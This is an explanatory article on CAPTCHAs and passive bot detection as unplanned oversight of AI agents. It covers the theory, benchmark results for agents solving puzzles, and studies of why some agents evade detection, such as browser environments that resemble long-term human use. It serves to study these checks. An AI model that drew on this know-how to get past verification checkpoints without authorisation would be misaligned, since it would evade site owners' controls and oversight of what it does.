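# CAPTCHAs and human-verification checkpoints as oversight of AI agents

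## What a human-verification checkpoint is for

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that websites use to distinguish human visitors from software. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". It refers to Alan Turing's proposal that a human judge question a hidden partner and guess whether it is human, but in a CAPTCHA the judge is a program. Most people know it as a warped word to type out or a grid of photographs where they pick the ones with traffic lights. "Checkpoint" is a broader term for any step where a site asks for evidence of a human before going on, such as a puzzle, a phone check or an identity check.

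Sites set up checkpoints to keep out fairly simple scripts. They now also obstruct AI agents, which are AI models that act on their own through a browser, code or other tools to finish a task. An agent that tries to open an email account faces the same checkpoint as a spammer's script, and sometimes the checkpoint stops it. If nobody had given the agent permission to open that account, the checkpoint has worked as an unintended safeguard.

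### A lock made from an unsolved problem

Human-verification tests predate the term CAPTCHA. According to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), the search engine AltaVista put distorted text on its page for submitting web addresses in 1997. In a manuscript from the same year, *Verification of a human in the loop*, Naor proposed a general scheme in which a web service answers a request only after posing a problem that people find easy and that the best known programs often get wrong. AltaVista's version only had to beat off-the-shelf software for reading printed characters, and Naor gave no formal definition.

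Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) gave the formal account in *CAPTCHA*, using a method from cryptography. Cryptographers cannot prove that nobody will ever factor a 1024-bit number quickly, so they state this as a precise assumption and then prove that anyone who breaks the cipher must have found a way to factor quickly. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced factoring with an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence.

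A test is an $(\alpha, \beta, \eta)$-CAPTCHA, on their definition, if it meets two conditions:

1. At least a share $\alpha$ of people pass it with probability greater than $\beta$.
2. Anyone holding a program that passes with probability greater than $\eta$ can use it to build a program that solves a hard AI problem. "Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree such a program is difficult to find.

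Only experiment can establish the first condition. The second calls for a proof, but the proof depends on a consensus among researchers, and the four authors conceded that many of those researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. No theorem can show that programs must fail the test, because the human brain passes it and, on a mechanistic view, the brain is itself a program.

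They argued that the second condition creates what they called a win-win. Either the test holds and sites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and so solves a useful problem in AI. They hoped this would lead security researchers, and even malicious programmers, to advance the field. This was already happening. They reported that Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80 percent of the time. Years later, Google used people's CAPTCHA answers to label images for machine-learning datasets. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from W3C, the body that sets web standards, raises the possibility that this is "a classic vicious cycle", in which people who solve the puzzles help train the programs that will defeat those puzzles.

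The win-win argument for CAPTCHAs counts a program solving the test as a gain for AI research, but that is little comfort to the site's operator, who loses the protection. The argument also covers only attackers who write programs. A spammer who pays people to solve the puzzles gets through without advancing AI, and W3C treats such crowd-sourcing as a known way around CAPTCHAs.

### What follows once the problem is solved

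Von Ahn and colleagues proposed changing the problem a CAPTCHA uses once programs can solve it. Unlike a cipher, which may have to protect a secret for decades, a CAPTCHA has to resist programs only for the short time in which the visitor answers, so a program that solves it later does not invalidate earlier sign-ups. The replacement must be a problem that people still solve better than programs. A computer must also be able to generate endless new instances of it together with their answers, which rules out many hard problems.

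They also noted that a CAPTCHA lacks the dial that ciphers have. When 1024-bit numbers become too easy to factor, a cryptographer moves to 2048 bits. The nearest equivalent for a CAPTCHA is repetition. If the best program passes one round with probability 0.10, it passes two in a row with probability 0.01. In general a site can run $m$ rounds and admit whoever passes more than $k$ of them, and to push both kinds of error below $\varepsilon$ it needs a number of rounds of the order of

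$$m = O\!\left(\frac{1}{(\beta-\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The bound on the number of rounds is inversely proportional to the square of $\beta - \eta$, the gap between people and programs. When the gap shrinks to a tenth, the bound grows a hundredfold, and real people have to complete every round. When the gap is zero, no number of rounds helps. For many puzzles the gap has closed or nearly closed. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents, and the best solved 90 percent of the standard puzzles. Stronger models have come out since.

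Distorted text was the first kind of test to fail. Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, reported that Google's own software could read even the hardest variant with 99.8 percent accuracy. Google, whose reCAPTCHA service supplies the test to other sites, added a new puzzle, the grid of pictures, but its main response was to rely less on puzzles. Software scored how each visitor behaved before, during and after the test. Most visitors just ticked a box, and a puzzle appeared only when the score left it unclear whether the visitor was human.

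A company's private risk score departs further from the 2003 paper than a new puzzle would. Von Ahn and colleagues required that the test's code be public, with only the random draws hidden from the attacker, and they expressly excluded any test whose security rested on a secret database or secret code. The risk score fails that requirement. It may work very well, but no proof ties its failure to progress in AI, and its strength depends partly on how little outsiders know about it.

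### The kinds of checkpoint

Puzzle challenges are the checkpoints that a visitor sees and must solve. They include distorted text, picture grids, distorted speech, small logic or arithmetic questions, and sliders or simple games in which the visitor moves a piece into place. Most of them test the senses, which is why they exclude some people. A blind visitor cannot read distorted text, and an audio version may not help either. W3C cites a press test of Hotmail's audio version in which none of four people with good hearing could make out the words.

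Passive checks use evidence from the browser, device, network and behaviour, without showing a puzzle. This evidence can include cursor movements, typing rhythm, the network address's reputation or cookies already in the browser. Rijo describes the version of reCAPTCHA that Google released in 2018, which gives the site a score between 0 and 1. The site's operator decides how to handle a low score. Newer products keep monitoring visitors after entry. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* describes a 2026 tool that tracks a visitor's whole session, made by Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for much of the web.

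Phone and identity checks require something that is harder to duplicate than a browser. A site may send a code to a registered phone, accept a digital certificate from an issuer that has seen proof of identity, or check a fingerprint or face. These methods make it more expensive to create a thousand false accounts, but they also reduce the visitor's anonymity to varying degrees.

Proof-of-work checks are also grouped with human verification, although they gather no evidence that the visitor is human. They make the visitor's computer finish an otherwise useless calculation before the page loads. A person loading one page hardly notices this, but a program loading a million pages has to do a million calculations.

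### Who sets them, and against what

A site's owner decides whether to have a checkpoint and usually rents it from a supplier. Google's reCAPTCHA had by far the largest share when W3C surveyed the field in 2021. Cloudflare's checks appeared 2.14 billion times a day in 2023, 5.35 billion in 2025, and 7.67 billion by the time *The most-seen UI on the Internet?*, by Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore, described their redesign of the checks. Cloudflare shows the full-page version when it detects suspicious activity or when the site's owner has chosen strict settings.

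Site owners fear the volume of activity that programs can produce. Von Ahn and colleagues opened their paper with a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own departments, and the two schools finished with 21,032 and 21,156 votes, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. The other uses the paper listed for CAPTCHAs were similar: blocking programs that signed up for thousands of free email accounts a minute, unwanted search-engine crawlers, spam, and programs that tried one password after another.

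The fullest catalogue is *Automated Threats to Web Applications*, from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. It names 21 threats, including mass account creation, scraping (copying a site's content in bulk), spamming, testing stolen card numbers, and scalping (buying up tickets or other scarce goods by unfair means). It also lists solving anti-automation tests as a separate threat. OWASP observes that these events often involve misuse of a site's valid functions rather than a break-in. Anyone may open an account or buy a ticket, and much of the harm comes from doing so on a large scale.

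None of these lists includes supervising AI, and nobody designed the checkpoints for it. An agent that exceeds its instructions may take a single wrong action, at an ordinary pace, on a site it has never visited. A check that an owner has tuned to detect floods of traffic is unlikely to catch this, but it may well stop an agent on a harmless errand because the agent's browser looks unusual.

### Is a human present, and is the visitor allowed?

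A checkpoint collects evidence of whether a visitor is human, and the site then treats that evidence as settling whether the visitor is authorised. For a long time this did little damage, because most programs that tried to open accounts were malicious and most people were not. But it was never exact, since a ticket tout working by hand is unwelcome despite being human, and most sites welcome search engine crawlers, which are programs.

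Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) states, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Website owners want to know whether traffic is an attack, whether a crawler sends back enough readers to justify its load, and whether anybody sees the advertisements. Cloudflare finds no meaningful difference between an AI assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand. The company sells tools for sorting traffic, so it has an interest in making the sorting more complicated than a yes or no, but the distinction between wanted traffic and human traffic still holds up.

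A login shows which account is in use and what that account may do, but not whether a person or a script is using it. W3C notes that sites have found login alone to be inadequate protection, so site owners use a password to check permission and add a CAPTCHA to check that a person is present.

An agent can be authorised by its user, by the site, or by both. If a user tells an agent to buy a ticket from a seller whose terms forbid automated buying, the agent has the user's permission but not the site's. The reverse is true when an agent does something its user never asked for on a site that welcomes programs. At most, a checkpoint enforces the site's restrictions, and only to the extent that the absence of a human is a good proxy for the absence of permission. It doesn't show what the user wanted.

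### Five things a checkpoint can do

Oversight of an AI system means that people can see what it does and can stop or correct it. The developer, the company that runs the system, or the user normally does this work. They know what task they set and can read the system's logs. A counterparty is any site, company or person that an agent deals with and that neither built nor runs the agent. Counterparties see only a few of the agent's requests and don't know the instructions behind them. They contribute to oversight mostly through friction, which is the delay, cost and failure that their checks impose on an agent.

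"Stopping bots" bundles together several effects that can come apart, and a checkpoint may have any of these five:

1. It can block. AltaVista's patent, as Rijo summarises it, describes a server that drops the connection if no correct answer arrives in time.
2. It can slow. Cloudflare's estimate, which W3C repeats, is that a person needs 32 seconds on average for a CAPTCHA.
3. It can charge, in computing time, in a phone number, or in wages for someone to solve the puzzle.
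4. It can signal to the agent that it has reached a boundary, a place where the site wants a person.
5. It can leave a record of who tried to pass, when, and with what result.

Blocking depends on what the agent can do, and it is the only one of the five purposes that a high solving rate completely defeats. Slowing and charging depend on scale. A 32-second check adds 89 hours to 10,000 sign-ups, which would hurt a spammer working by hand, but it is no obstacle to an agent that needs one account.

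A checkpoint's signal that bots are unwelcome works only if the agent heeds it. In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues discussed the tag that site owners can add to a web page to ask search engines to stay away. Crawlers from large companies respected the tag, and von Ahn and colleagues wanted CAPTCHAs for the bots that would not. A puzzle that any agent can solve is closer to that tag, because it still signals that bots are unwelcome but relies on the agent to stop. A silent, passive check does not give even that signal. It may lower a score on the site's server while the agent carries on with no indication that anyone objected.

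Finally, the site keeps the record of the check, and the people responsible for the agent may never see it. The record can also be wrong, because when an agent passes, the site's log shows a successful human verification. Even an accurate entry is hard to act on, because the web does not require visitors to identify themselves. Cloudflare points out that a blocked visitor can return under a new account with its reputation intact.

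## How well AI models solve puzzle challenges

To get past a puzzle, an agent must find it on the page, work out the answer, click or drag in the right place, notice whether the page changed as expected, and submit before time runs out. Older research on solving CAPTCHAs mostly tested whether a program could give the right answer when shown a picture. Recent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, put an agent in a browser and score the whole sequence. In 2026 the best scores on these benchmarks ranged from 17 to 90 percent depending on the puzzles, though the models tested were much the same.

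### Ten families of puzzle

Song and colleagues published HLL, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", in June 2026. They ran the agents in a closed test environment, away from any real site. At each step, the agent received a screenshot of the current page and responded with an action, such as a click or a drag. The run ended when the agent submitted an answer or reached either the action limit or the 1,200-second time limit.

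The puzzles fall into ten families. In one, the agent types out distorted text, and in another, it answers a small arithmetic or logic question. In two, it clicks in a given order on photographs or icons. In two more, it drags a slider into line or a jigsaw piece into its gap. Another two involve selecting every picture that shows a certain kind of thing or choosing the one patch that completes an image. In the last two, the agent swaps misplaced tiles until a picture is correct or moves pieces on a small board until five are in a row.

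Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0 percent of puzzles shown alone on a clean page, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 73.8 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 70.0 percent. The other five models ranged from 58.2 percent for Grok-4 down to 9.4 percent for Qwen-Max.

The scores behind these averages differ widely between puzzle families. Four of the eight models made no mistakes on distorted text, the original CAPTCHA. Opus 4.6 scored above 96 percent on eight of the ten families, but only 63 percent on the board puzzle and 55.5 percent on icons in order. No other model scored above 33 percent on the icons.

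The difference between models matters for oversight because a puzzle that stops Qwen-Max nine times in ten but Opus 4.6 only one time in ten mainly blocks weaker agents. The agents that could do the most damage past the checkpoint get through most easily.

Song and colleagues also placed the puzzles on more realistic pages, among other content and decoy buttons. Opus 4.6's score fell to 79.2 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 65.8 percent, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 70.4 percent.

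### Harder puzzles, and answers that need a record

HLL has two harder settings. One changes the puzzles themselves. The slider has a smaller handle and has to stop closer to the right spot, the jigsaw gap lies in a low-contrast part of the picture, and the tile puzzle has two swapped pairs instead of one.

The other setting leaves the puzzle alone and checks how the agent arrived at its answer. Let $\tau$ be the full record of an attempt, $\hat y(\tau)$ the answer the agent submitted, and $y$ the correct answer. The validator $V_f(\tau)$ equals 1 if the recorded actions satisfy the rules for puzzle family $f$, and 0 if they do not. The score for the attempt is then

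$$S(\tau) = \mathbf{1}[\hat y(\tau) = y]\cdot V_f(\tau).$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is the product of the two factors, so a correct answer with an unsupported record scores 0. Song and colleagues use only the first factor on clean pages and in the harder variants.

The validator's rules differ by puzzle family. Slider puzzles require a continuous drag over a real distance. In ordered-click puzzles, the validator rejects implausibly regular click patterns, and in tile puzzles, every swap must be legal. In some families, it also rejects an agent that keeps repeating the same wrong selection.

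Only five families have hard variants and only eight have rules for the record, so the overall averages are the wrong baseline for both. The table lists each result next to the same model's clean-page score on the same families. The five-family baselines are averages of HLL's scores for those families.

| Model | Clean page, all ten families (%) | Clean page, the five with hard variants (%) | Hard variants (%) | Clean page, the eight with record checks (%) | Record checked (%) |
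|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 97.8 | 62 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 73.7 | 24 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 37 | 65.8 | 26.3 |

The leading model, Opus 4.6, shows a larger drop on the hard variants when they are compared with the normal versions of the same five puzzle families rather than with its overall average. It solved nearly all the normal puzzles in those families, but its success rate fell by more than a third of that level on the hard variants. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on the slider puzzle fell from 92 percent to zero.

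The hard variants may give site owners a way to adjust difficulty that CAPTCHAs were supposed to lack, but HLL's results cover only models. A site needs a test that people pass more often than programs do, and a narrower slider also trips up people, particularly on a phone or with an unsteady hand. Without human scores on the same variants, nobody can tell whether the harder setting widens the gap between people and programs or just makes both fail more often.

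The record check has the largest effect and is the hardest to interpret. With it, Opus 4.6's score fell from 98 percent to 10 percent on the slider and from 96.5 percent to zero on the tiles, but barely fell on the board puzzle. The check cannot have made the model worse at seeing where the slider should stop. Song and colleagues attribute such failures to missing evidence of interaction, broken movements, and histories that don't match the submitted answer. They conclude that the check measures a separate skill, the ability to carry out a valid process from start to finish.

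That seems partly right, but some of the failures may come from the software that turns a model's decision into mouse events, which developers can change without improving the model. If so, the fall from 88.0 to 23.8 percent would be a poor guide to how long the barrier will last.

The individual figures are also noisy. By the formula above, checking the record only removes successes, so it cannot raise a score on the same attempts. Yet GPT-5.4's score on the tiles rose from 36.5 percent without the check to 50.25 percent with it. The two figures must come from different attempts, and a single family's score can evidently differ by a dozen points or more between them. Opus 4.6's overall drop is far too large to be noise, but its narrow loss to GPT-5.4 under the record check (23.8 against 26.3) means very little.

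### Where the attempts go wrong

Song and colleagues read through the failed attempts and found that models of different strength fail in different ways. Weaker models misread distorted characters or confuse similar pictures. Mid-ranked models often identify the right target but click beside it. The strongest models mostly fail on puzzles that require several actions that depend on each other.

Clicking icons in order is hard because the agent has to recognise each icon, remember which ones it has already clicked and click the next one, and a single mistake fails the sequence. In the failed attempts, agents lost track of their earlier selections, repeated completed steps or submitted too early. Icon puzzles had the lowest average success rate of any puzzle family across the eight models, at 21.0 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for distorted text.

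Dragging a puzzle piece requires precision that recognising a picture does not. An agent may understand that the piece belongs in the gap but misjudge the distance, so it stops short or overshoots, and sometimes it repeats the same movement. Tighter tolerances turn these near-misses into failures, which helps explain why agents struggled so much with the hard sliders.

In tile and board puzzles, every move changes the state of the puzzle. The agent has to work out which piece is out of place, predict how a move will affect the rest, and look again afterwards. Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 96.5 percent with one swapped pair of tiles to 40 percent with two, where there are more possible corrections to search through.

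Agents across several families recover poorly from failed attempts. They often recognised that an attempt had failed, but then refreshed the page repeatedly, resubmitted the old answer or clicked the same coordinates again. On cluttered pages, some agents kept clicking where the puzzle would have been on a clean page.

HLL's time limit is twenty minutes for a task that Cloudflare estimates takes a person about half a minute. A live puzzle may expire much sooner. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested agents in 2025 on the demonstration page for Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56 percent and GPT-5 in 28 percent. GPT-5 reasoned longest between actions and kept selecting and unselecting the same squares, so its puzzles timed out more often.

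Roundtable ran 75 trials, 25 per model, so the gap between Sonnet and Gemini was a single success. Roundtable also builds systems for proving that a user is human, which gives it a commercial interest in whether CAPTCHAs look adequate. GPT-5's deficit is still large enough to take seriously, and the explanation fits what Roundtable observed in the attempts. Slow deliberation has since caused problems for a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A puzzle expired while it was still comparing shapes, according to a press report quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026).

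### Weighting puzzles by how common they are

HLL weights its ten families equally, but an agent on the open web encounters some more often than others. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *MirrorCAPTCHA*. They started with 15,000 of the best-connected sites in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and could reach about 10,000 of them. They sent an agent to each site's sign-up and login pages to see whether a puzzle appeared.

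It did on 2,095 sites. Wu and colleagues grouped the puzzles into 18 types and estimated how often a visitor would meet each type by simulating a random walk along the connections between sites. If type $i$ has an estimated share $p_i$ of all encounters, and the agent solves $S_i$ of the $N_i$ test puzzles of that type, the weighted pass rate is

$$\text{WPR} = \sum_{i=1}^{18} p_i\,\frac{S_i}{N_i}\times 100\%.$$

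The weights are very uneven. Grids of nine pictures account for 35.9 percent of the estimated encounters, single images cut into sixteen squares for another 34.8 percent, and six varieties of distorted text for about 17 percent. These shares come from a random walk, which is only a model of how people browse. A different model would change the shares, but the two kinds of grid would still dominate the score unless the change were large.

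The best general-purpose model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40.2 percent. It solved 64 percent of the nine-picture grids but only 15 percent of the sixteen-square ones. If it had done as well on the sixteen-square grids as on the nine-picture ones, its total score would have been about 17 points higher. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model specifically for CAPTCHAs, which scored 49.6 percent, and decided not to release it.

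Many of the failures on sixteen-square grids were near-misses. Wu and colleagues also scored how close each attempt came to a full solution, and for these grids the score penalised both missed squares and wrongly chosen ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 70 out of 100, even though it passed few of the puzzles.

A modest improvement in an agent's vision can produce a sudden jump in its pass rate on image-grid CAPTCHAs, because the agent has to judge every square correctly. Suppose it judges each square correctly with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent. It then solves a nine-square grid with probability $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ and a sixteen-square grid with probability $0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$. If its accuracy per square rises to 0.97, its chance of solving the sixteen-square grid more than triples, to 0.61. Real errors are not independent, because an agent that misjudges the edge of a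 bus will probably get several neighbouring squares wrong, but the general point still holds. A low pass rate today therefore gives a site less margin against better agents than it seems to.

Roundtable's results are consistent with this. On individual challenges, its three models solved between 23 and 56 percent of the fixed nine-picture grids, but each solved less than 2 percent of the sixteen-square ones. The models had trouble with objects that were partly hidden or extended across squares, and they nearly always selected a perfect rectangle. The Roundtable team found the sixteen-square grids easier than the others, because once a person has spotted one square of a motorcycle, the adjoining ones are obvious.

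When a grid replaced a picture after each click, agents often mistook the new picture for an error message and tried to undo their correct clicks.

Some of the zeros in MirrorCAPTCHA come from the agent framework rather than the model. Wu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in a framework that treats an image as a single object, so the agent could not click on a chosen spot inside an image or drag a piece across it. It scored zero on all six CAPTCHA types that require either action. Those types make up about 8 percent of the total weight, so the limitation lowered its score by at most about 8 points. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8 percent in one framework and 23.6 percent in another.

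### Scores since 2025

Earlier AI results were much lower. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, including sliders, jigsaws, counting tasks and clicking in order. People solved 93.3 percent of them. The best agent, running OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0 percent, and GPT-4o solved 5.7 percent.

Luo and colleagues thought the models were overthinking. They asked people and models to count the steps needed to solve a puzzle. For one puzzle that required clicking icons in order, a person counted three steps: look at the reference, find and click the icons, and submit. For a puzzle of the same type, the o3 model counted five, including memorising the order and checking the page after each click. The step counts show how a model describes a solution, so they are only indirect evidence of why it fails, but they are consistent with the timeouts that Roundtable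 saw a few months later.

Comparing o3's 40 percent with Opus 4.6's 90 percent exaggerates a year's progress. Luo and colleagues left out distorted text because older programs could already solve it, while HLL includes it, and half the models tested on HLL got it completely right. The puzzles also come from different makers, and the agents ran in different software. In *CaptchaArena* (2026), a later benchmark, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged between 49.4 and 69.2 percent, against 94.1 percent for people. Agents have clearly improved since 2025, but no benchmark has tested successive generations of models on the same puzzles, so the speed of the improvement is uncertain.

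Puzzle design can still open a wide gap between people and AI models. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hides each answer in three seconds of moving dots. A single frame looks like noise, but the dots that form a letter, an object or a walking figure move differently from the background. A person watching them sees the shape at once and then picks one of six answers.

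Zhang and colleagues tested people and AI agents, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, on puzzles camouflaged by a moving background. People got 99.6 percent right, while the best agent got 16.8 percent, about what blind guessing would give. The researchers also made a version with the same questions and page but no moving background, and concluded from the comparison that the camouflage was the main source of difficulty.

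By the standards of the original theory of CAPTCHAs, this is an excellent puzzle. Two rounds in a row would let through about 99 percent of people and 3 percent of guessing agents. That may not last, because the agents viewed the page through screenshots, and part of the gap may come from how they look at a page rather than from a lasting limit of the models. Zhang and colleagues say that they are measuring a current gap and do not claim that machines will never close it.

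### Late-2026 models

All the benchmarks above tested models that their developers have since replaced. No published benchmark of puzzle challenges covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, or its late-2026 competitors.

The closest thing to a measurement is a demonstration described by Lausson (2026) in *« I'm Not a Robot »*. An OpenAI engineer reported that GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of a web game that parodies CAPTCHAs. The levels are meant to exasperate people, so finishing the game suggests that the model can solve many kinds of unfamiliar puzzles. But one completed game doesn't establish a success rate. The game also doesn't check players' network addresses or lock them out for failing too often.

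Other tests give indirect evidence about the weaknesses that HLL exposed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose organisers compare how many actions a model needs with how many the median person who completed the level needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than that person on 96.0 percent of levels. An agent that kept losing track of the board or repeating failed moves could hardly do this, so the failures in ordered selection and tile puzzles are probably much rarer now. Action counts are weaker evidence of whether a drag ends in the right place, and no evidence of whether the agent finishes before a puzzle expires.

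Late-2026 models will probably do considerably better than Opus 4.6 on HLL's clean pages, though little room for improvement remains there. Their performance on HLL's record checks, or on the moving dots, is much harder to predict.

### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark score is the share of puzzles that an agent solves when given them and told to solve them. On a live site, a CAPTCHA supplier can also run passive checks, and it may turn away an agent that has given the right answer. Song and colleagues say that HLL does not reproduce the full bot detection of a production system, and their record check covers only what happens inside the puzzle.

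Limits on retries can matter as much as the solving rate. Roundtable told its agents to try at most five challenges, but they often lost count and continued, making 388 attempts over the 75 trials. These repeated attempts allowed Sonnet 4.5 to succeed in 60 percent of trials while solving fewer than half of even the easiest grids. A site that blocked visitors after two failures would have seen far fewer successes. It would also have blocked some people, since human pass rates range from 93 to nearly 100 percent in the benchmarks that report them.

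These omissions mostly make agents look better at getting through than they would be on a well-defended site. One has the opposite effect, because all the benchmarks start when a puzzle appears, and often none does. Wu and colleagues sent their agent to the places where sites usually put puzzles, and it found one on only about a fifth of the sites it could reach. An agent that failed every benchmark puzzle would have met none on the other sites, though some of them may have relied on passive checks or a code sent by phone.

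## Checks that judge the browser instead of setting a puzzle

A site that shows no puzzle may still be checking its visitors. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) examined the home pages of 10,000 popular sites. Of the sites the researchers could scan, 46 percent looked for at least one browser property whose only use is to reveal automation. The share of sites with passive checks is probably higher, because outside researchers cannot observe checks that run on a site's own server.

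Far fewer sites act on what they find. Gundelach and colleagues sent automated browsers on 40,000 visits, and sites refused between 6.8 and 15.2 percent of the visits, depending on the type of browser. They traced 82 percent of the refusals to bot detection. Among sites that Cloudflare serves, 37 percent blocked at least one of the browsers, compared with 5 percent of sites on Google's infrastructure. These figures count only outright refusals, so they miss any site that let the browser in but served it different content.

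### From signals to a score

A passive check uses evidence from the browser and device, the network, the visitor's behaviour and traces of earlier visits. Details such as the browser's version, screen size, fonts and type of processor together form a "fingerprint". No single signal is conclusive, so suppliers combine them with a formula learned from past visits. The commercial formulas are secret, but Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built an open one in *FP-Agent*. They described each visit to a test site with 468 numbers, 418 for the browser and 50 for behaviour, and trained a model on visits whose origin they knew. The model adds up the results of many small decision trees, each of which sorts a visit by a few of the numbers, such as the average gap between keystrokes.

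The site's owner then has to decide which scores are too low. Scores range from 0 to 1, and Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation gives a default threshold of 0.5. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* leaves the response to the owner, who might refuse a low-scoring visitor, ask for a phone code or just log the visit.

Two academic surveys show how much the choice of threshold matters. *A Bilingual Dataset for Testing Web Probing in the US and India* reviewed by hand anyone who scored below 0.3, because an unusual browser can also produce a low score. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* excluded everyone below 0.7. A real person who scored 0.6 would have passed the first survey's check and Google's default but been excluded from the second survey.

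Let $s$ be a visitor's score and $t$ the threshold, so that the site flags a visitor when $s < t$. Two rates describe the result:

$$d(t) = P(s < t \mid \text{automated}), \qquad f(t) = P(s < t \mid \text{human}).$$

The detection rate is the share of automated visits that the check identifies as automated, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real people it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold can increase either rate but can't lower it. A check that flagged everybody would detect every bot, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

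### Why an ordinary browser hides an agent

A simple script is fairly easy to spot. It may request pages without running the code on them, connect from a data centre, and take the same steps at the same intervals each time. An agent often works through a real browser and decides what to do next by looking at the page. Most of the agents that Wang and colleagues discuss use Chromium, the open-source software on which Chrome is built, so their browsers identify themselves much as a person's would. Some agents run on the user's computer and share the user's home connection.

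Wang and colleagues tested how much this hides. They had seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a dummy website. They had 56 students do the same tasks on their own computers. They then used the classifier to identify which agent, if any, had made each visit, and scored it with $F_1$, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications and equals 1 for a perfect result. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone and 0.9994 with behaviour alone.

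Fingerprints did poorly because they mostly reflected the machine. Three of the agents produced identical fingerprints when they ran on the same computer. No student's fingerprint matched an agent's, but the students had used different machines, and Wang and colleagues warn that such overlap may well occur in practice. An agent running on a student's laptop would probably have a fingerprint much like the student's.

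Behaviour distinguished the seven agents from people. People typed far more slowly and less evenly than the agents, several of which filled in a whole field at once. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Yet when Wang and colleagues tried Cloudflare's bot detection on the seven agents, it caught only one.

The classifier got its near-perfect score on agents and tasks it had been trained on, but a live site also has to deal with unfamiliar agents. Much of the telltale behaviour comes from the software around the model, which a developer can change in an update, and one of the seven agents typed differently when instructed to. The study is therefore good evidence that agents were distinguishable in early 2026, but weaker evidence that they will remain so. hCaptcha, a competitor of reCAPTCHA, similarly describes agents as harder to spot than traditional bots, "but not impossible".

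### Detection rates from zero to 100 percent

Commercial passive checks have performed very differently in tests. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five detection systems on 150 automated sessions each, split equally among simple scripts, tools that take over a person's browser, and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33 to 87 percent. Roundtable's own product had the highest rate, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha. Cloudflare's Turnstile and another system that relies mainly on device signals had the lowest.

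The Proof of Human benchmark, published in October 2026, tested five detection systems against three AI agents and two scripted bots, with 20 trials per pairing. hCaptcha detected 16, 0 and 6 percent of visits by the three agents, reCAPTCHA v3 detected 95, 100 and 72 percent, and Turnstile detected none. But reCAPTCHA v3 missed one of the scripted bots in every trial, because that bot was disguised.

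With 20 trials, these percentages are rough. A system that detects nothing in 20 attempts could still have a true detection rate of about 14 percent. Some trials probably dropped out, since every percentage would be a multiple of 5 if all 20 had been completed. But the gap between reCAPTCHA v3 and the other two is far too wide to be chance.

The October benchmark comes from a seller of one of the five systems, who had a reason to choose tasks and bots that made the competing systems look weak. The near-zero results for hCaptcha and Turnstile should therefore be treated with caution. reCAPTCHA v3's high scores are more believable, because a competitor had nothing to gain from them.

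hCaptcha's better showing in the earlier benchmark owed something to the scoring. hCaptcha sometimes shows a puzzle when its passive check is unsure, and Roundtable counted the visit as detected unless the agent solved the puzzle. Many agents refused to try. Roundtable therefore called the result an upper bound, and added that most agents solved the puzzles easily when they did attempt them. Part of what looked like detection was the agents' own restraint.

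reCAPTCHA v3's result is harder to square with earlier findings. In Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, the company had reported that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect agents in real browsers, based on a test with OpenAI's Operator agent. Google may have improved the check since then. The agents may also have run in different browser environments, and that alone can reverse the result.

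### What decides the outcome

In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) investigated why passive checks accept some agents and reject others. They built seven copies of a simple login page and protected each with a different version or setting of hCaptcha, reCAPTCHA or Turnstile. They kept the pages online for about six months before the tests to give checks that learn from a site's traffic some data. Each agent had to fill in and submit the form. An attempt counted as a success only if the check accepted the visit and the form went through.

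Most agents failed in their default state. They usually found the puzzles but could not solve them. On the passive checks, they often filled in and submitted the form, but the check rejected the visit. One agent failed because it declined to fill in login forms at all, not because it was detected.

Two agents had nearly indistinguishable clicks and key presses, and both took about 11 seconds, but reCAPTCHA v3 gave one of them scores between 0.1 and 0.3 and accepted the other. The main difference was that the accepted agent's browser environment resembled that of a browser in ordinary, long-term use.

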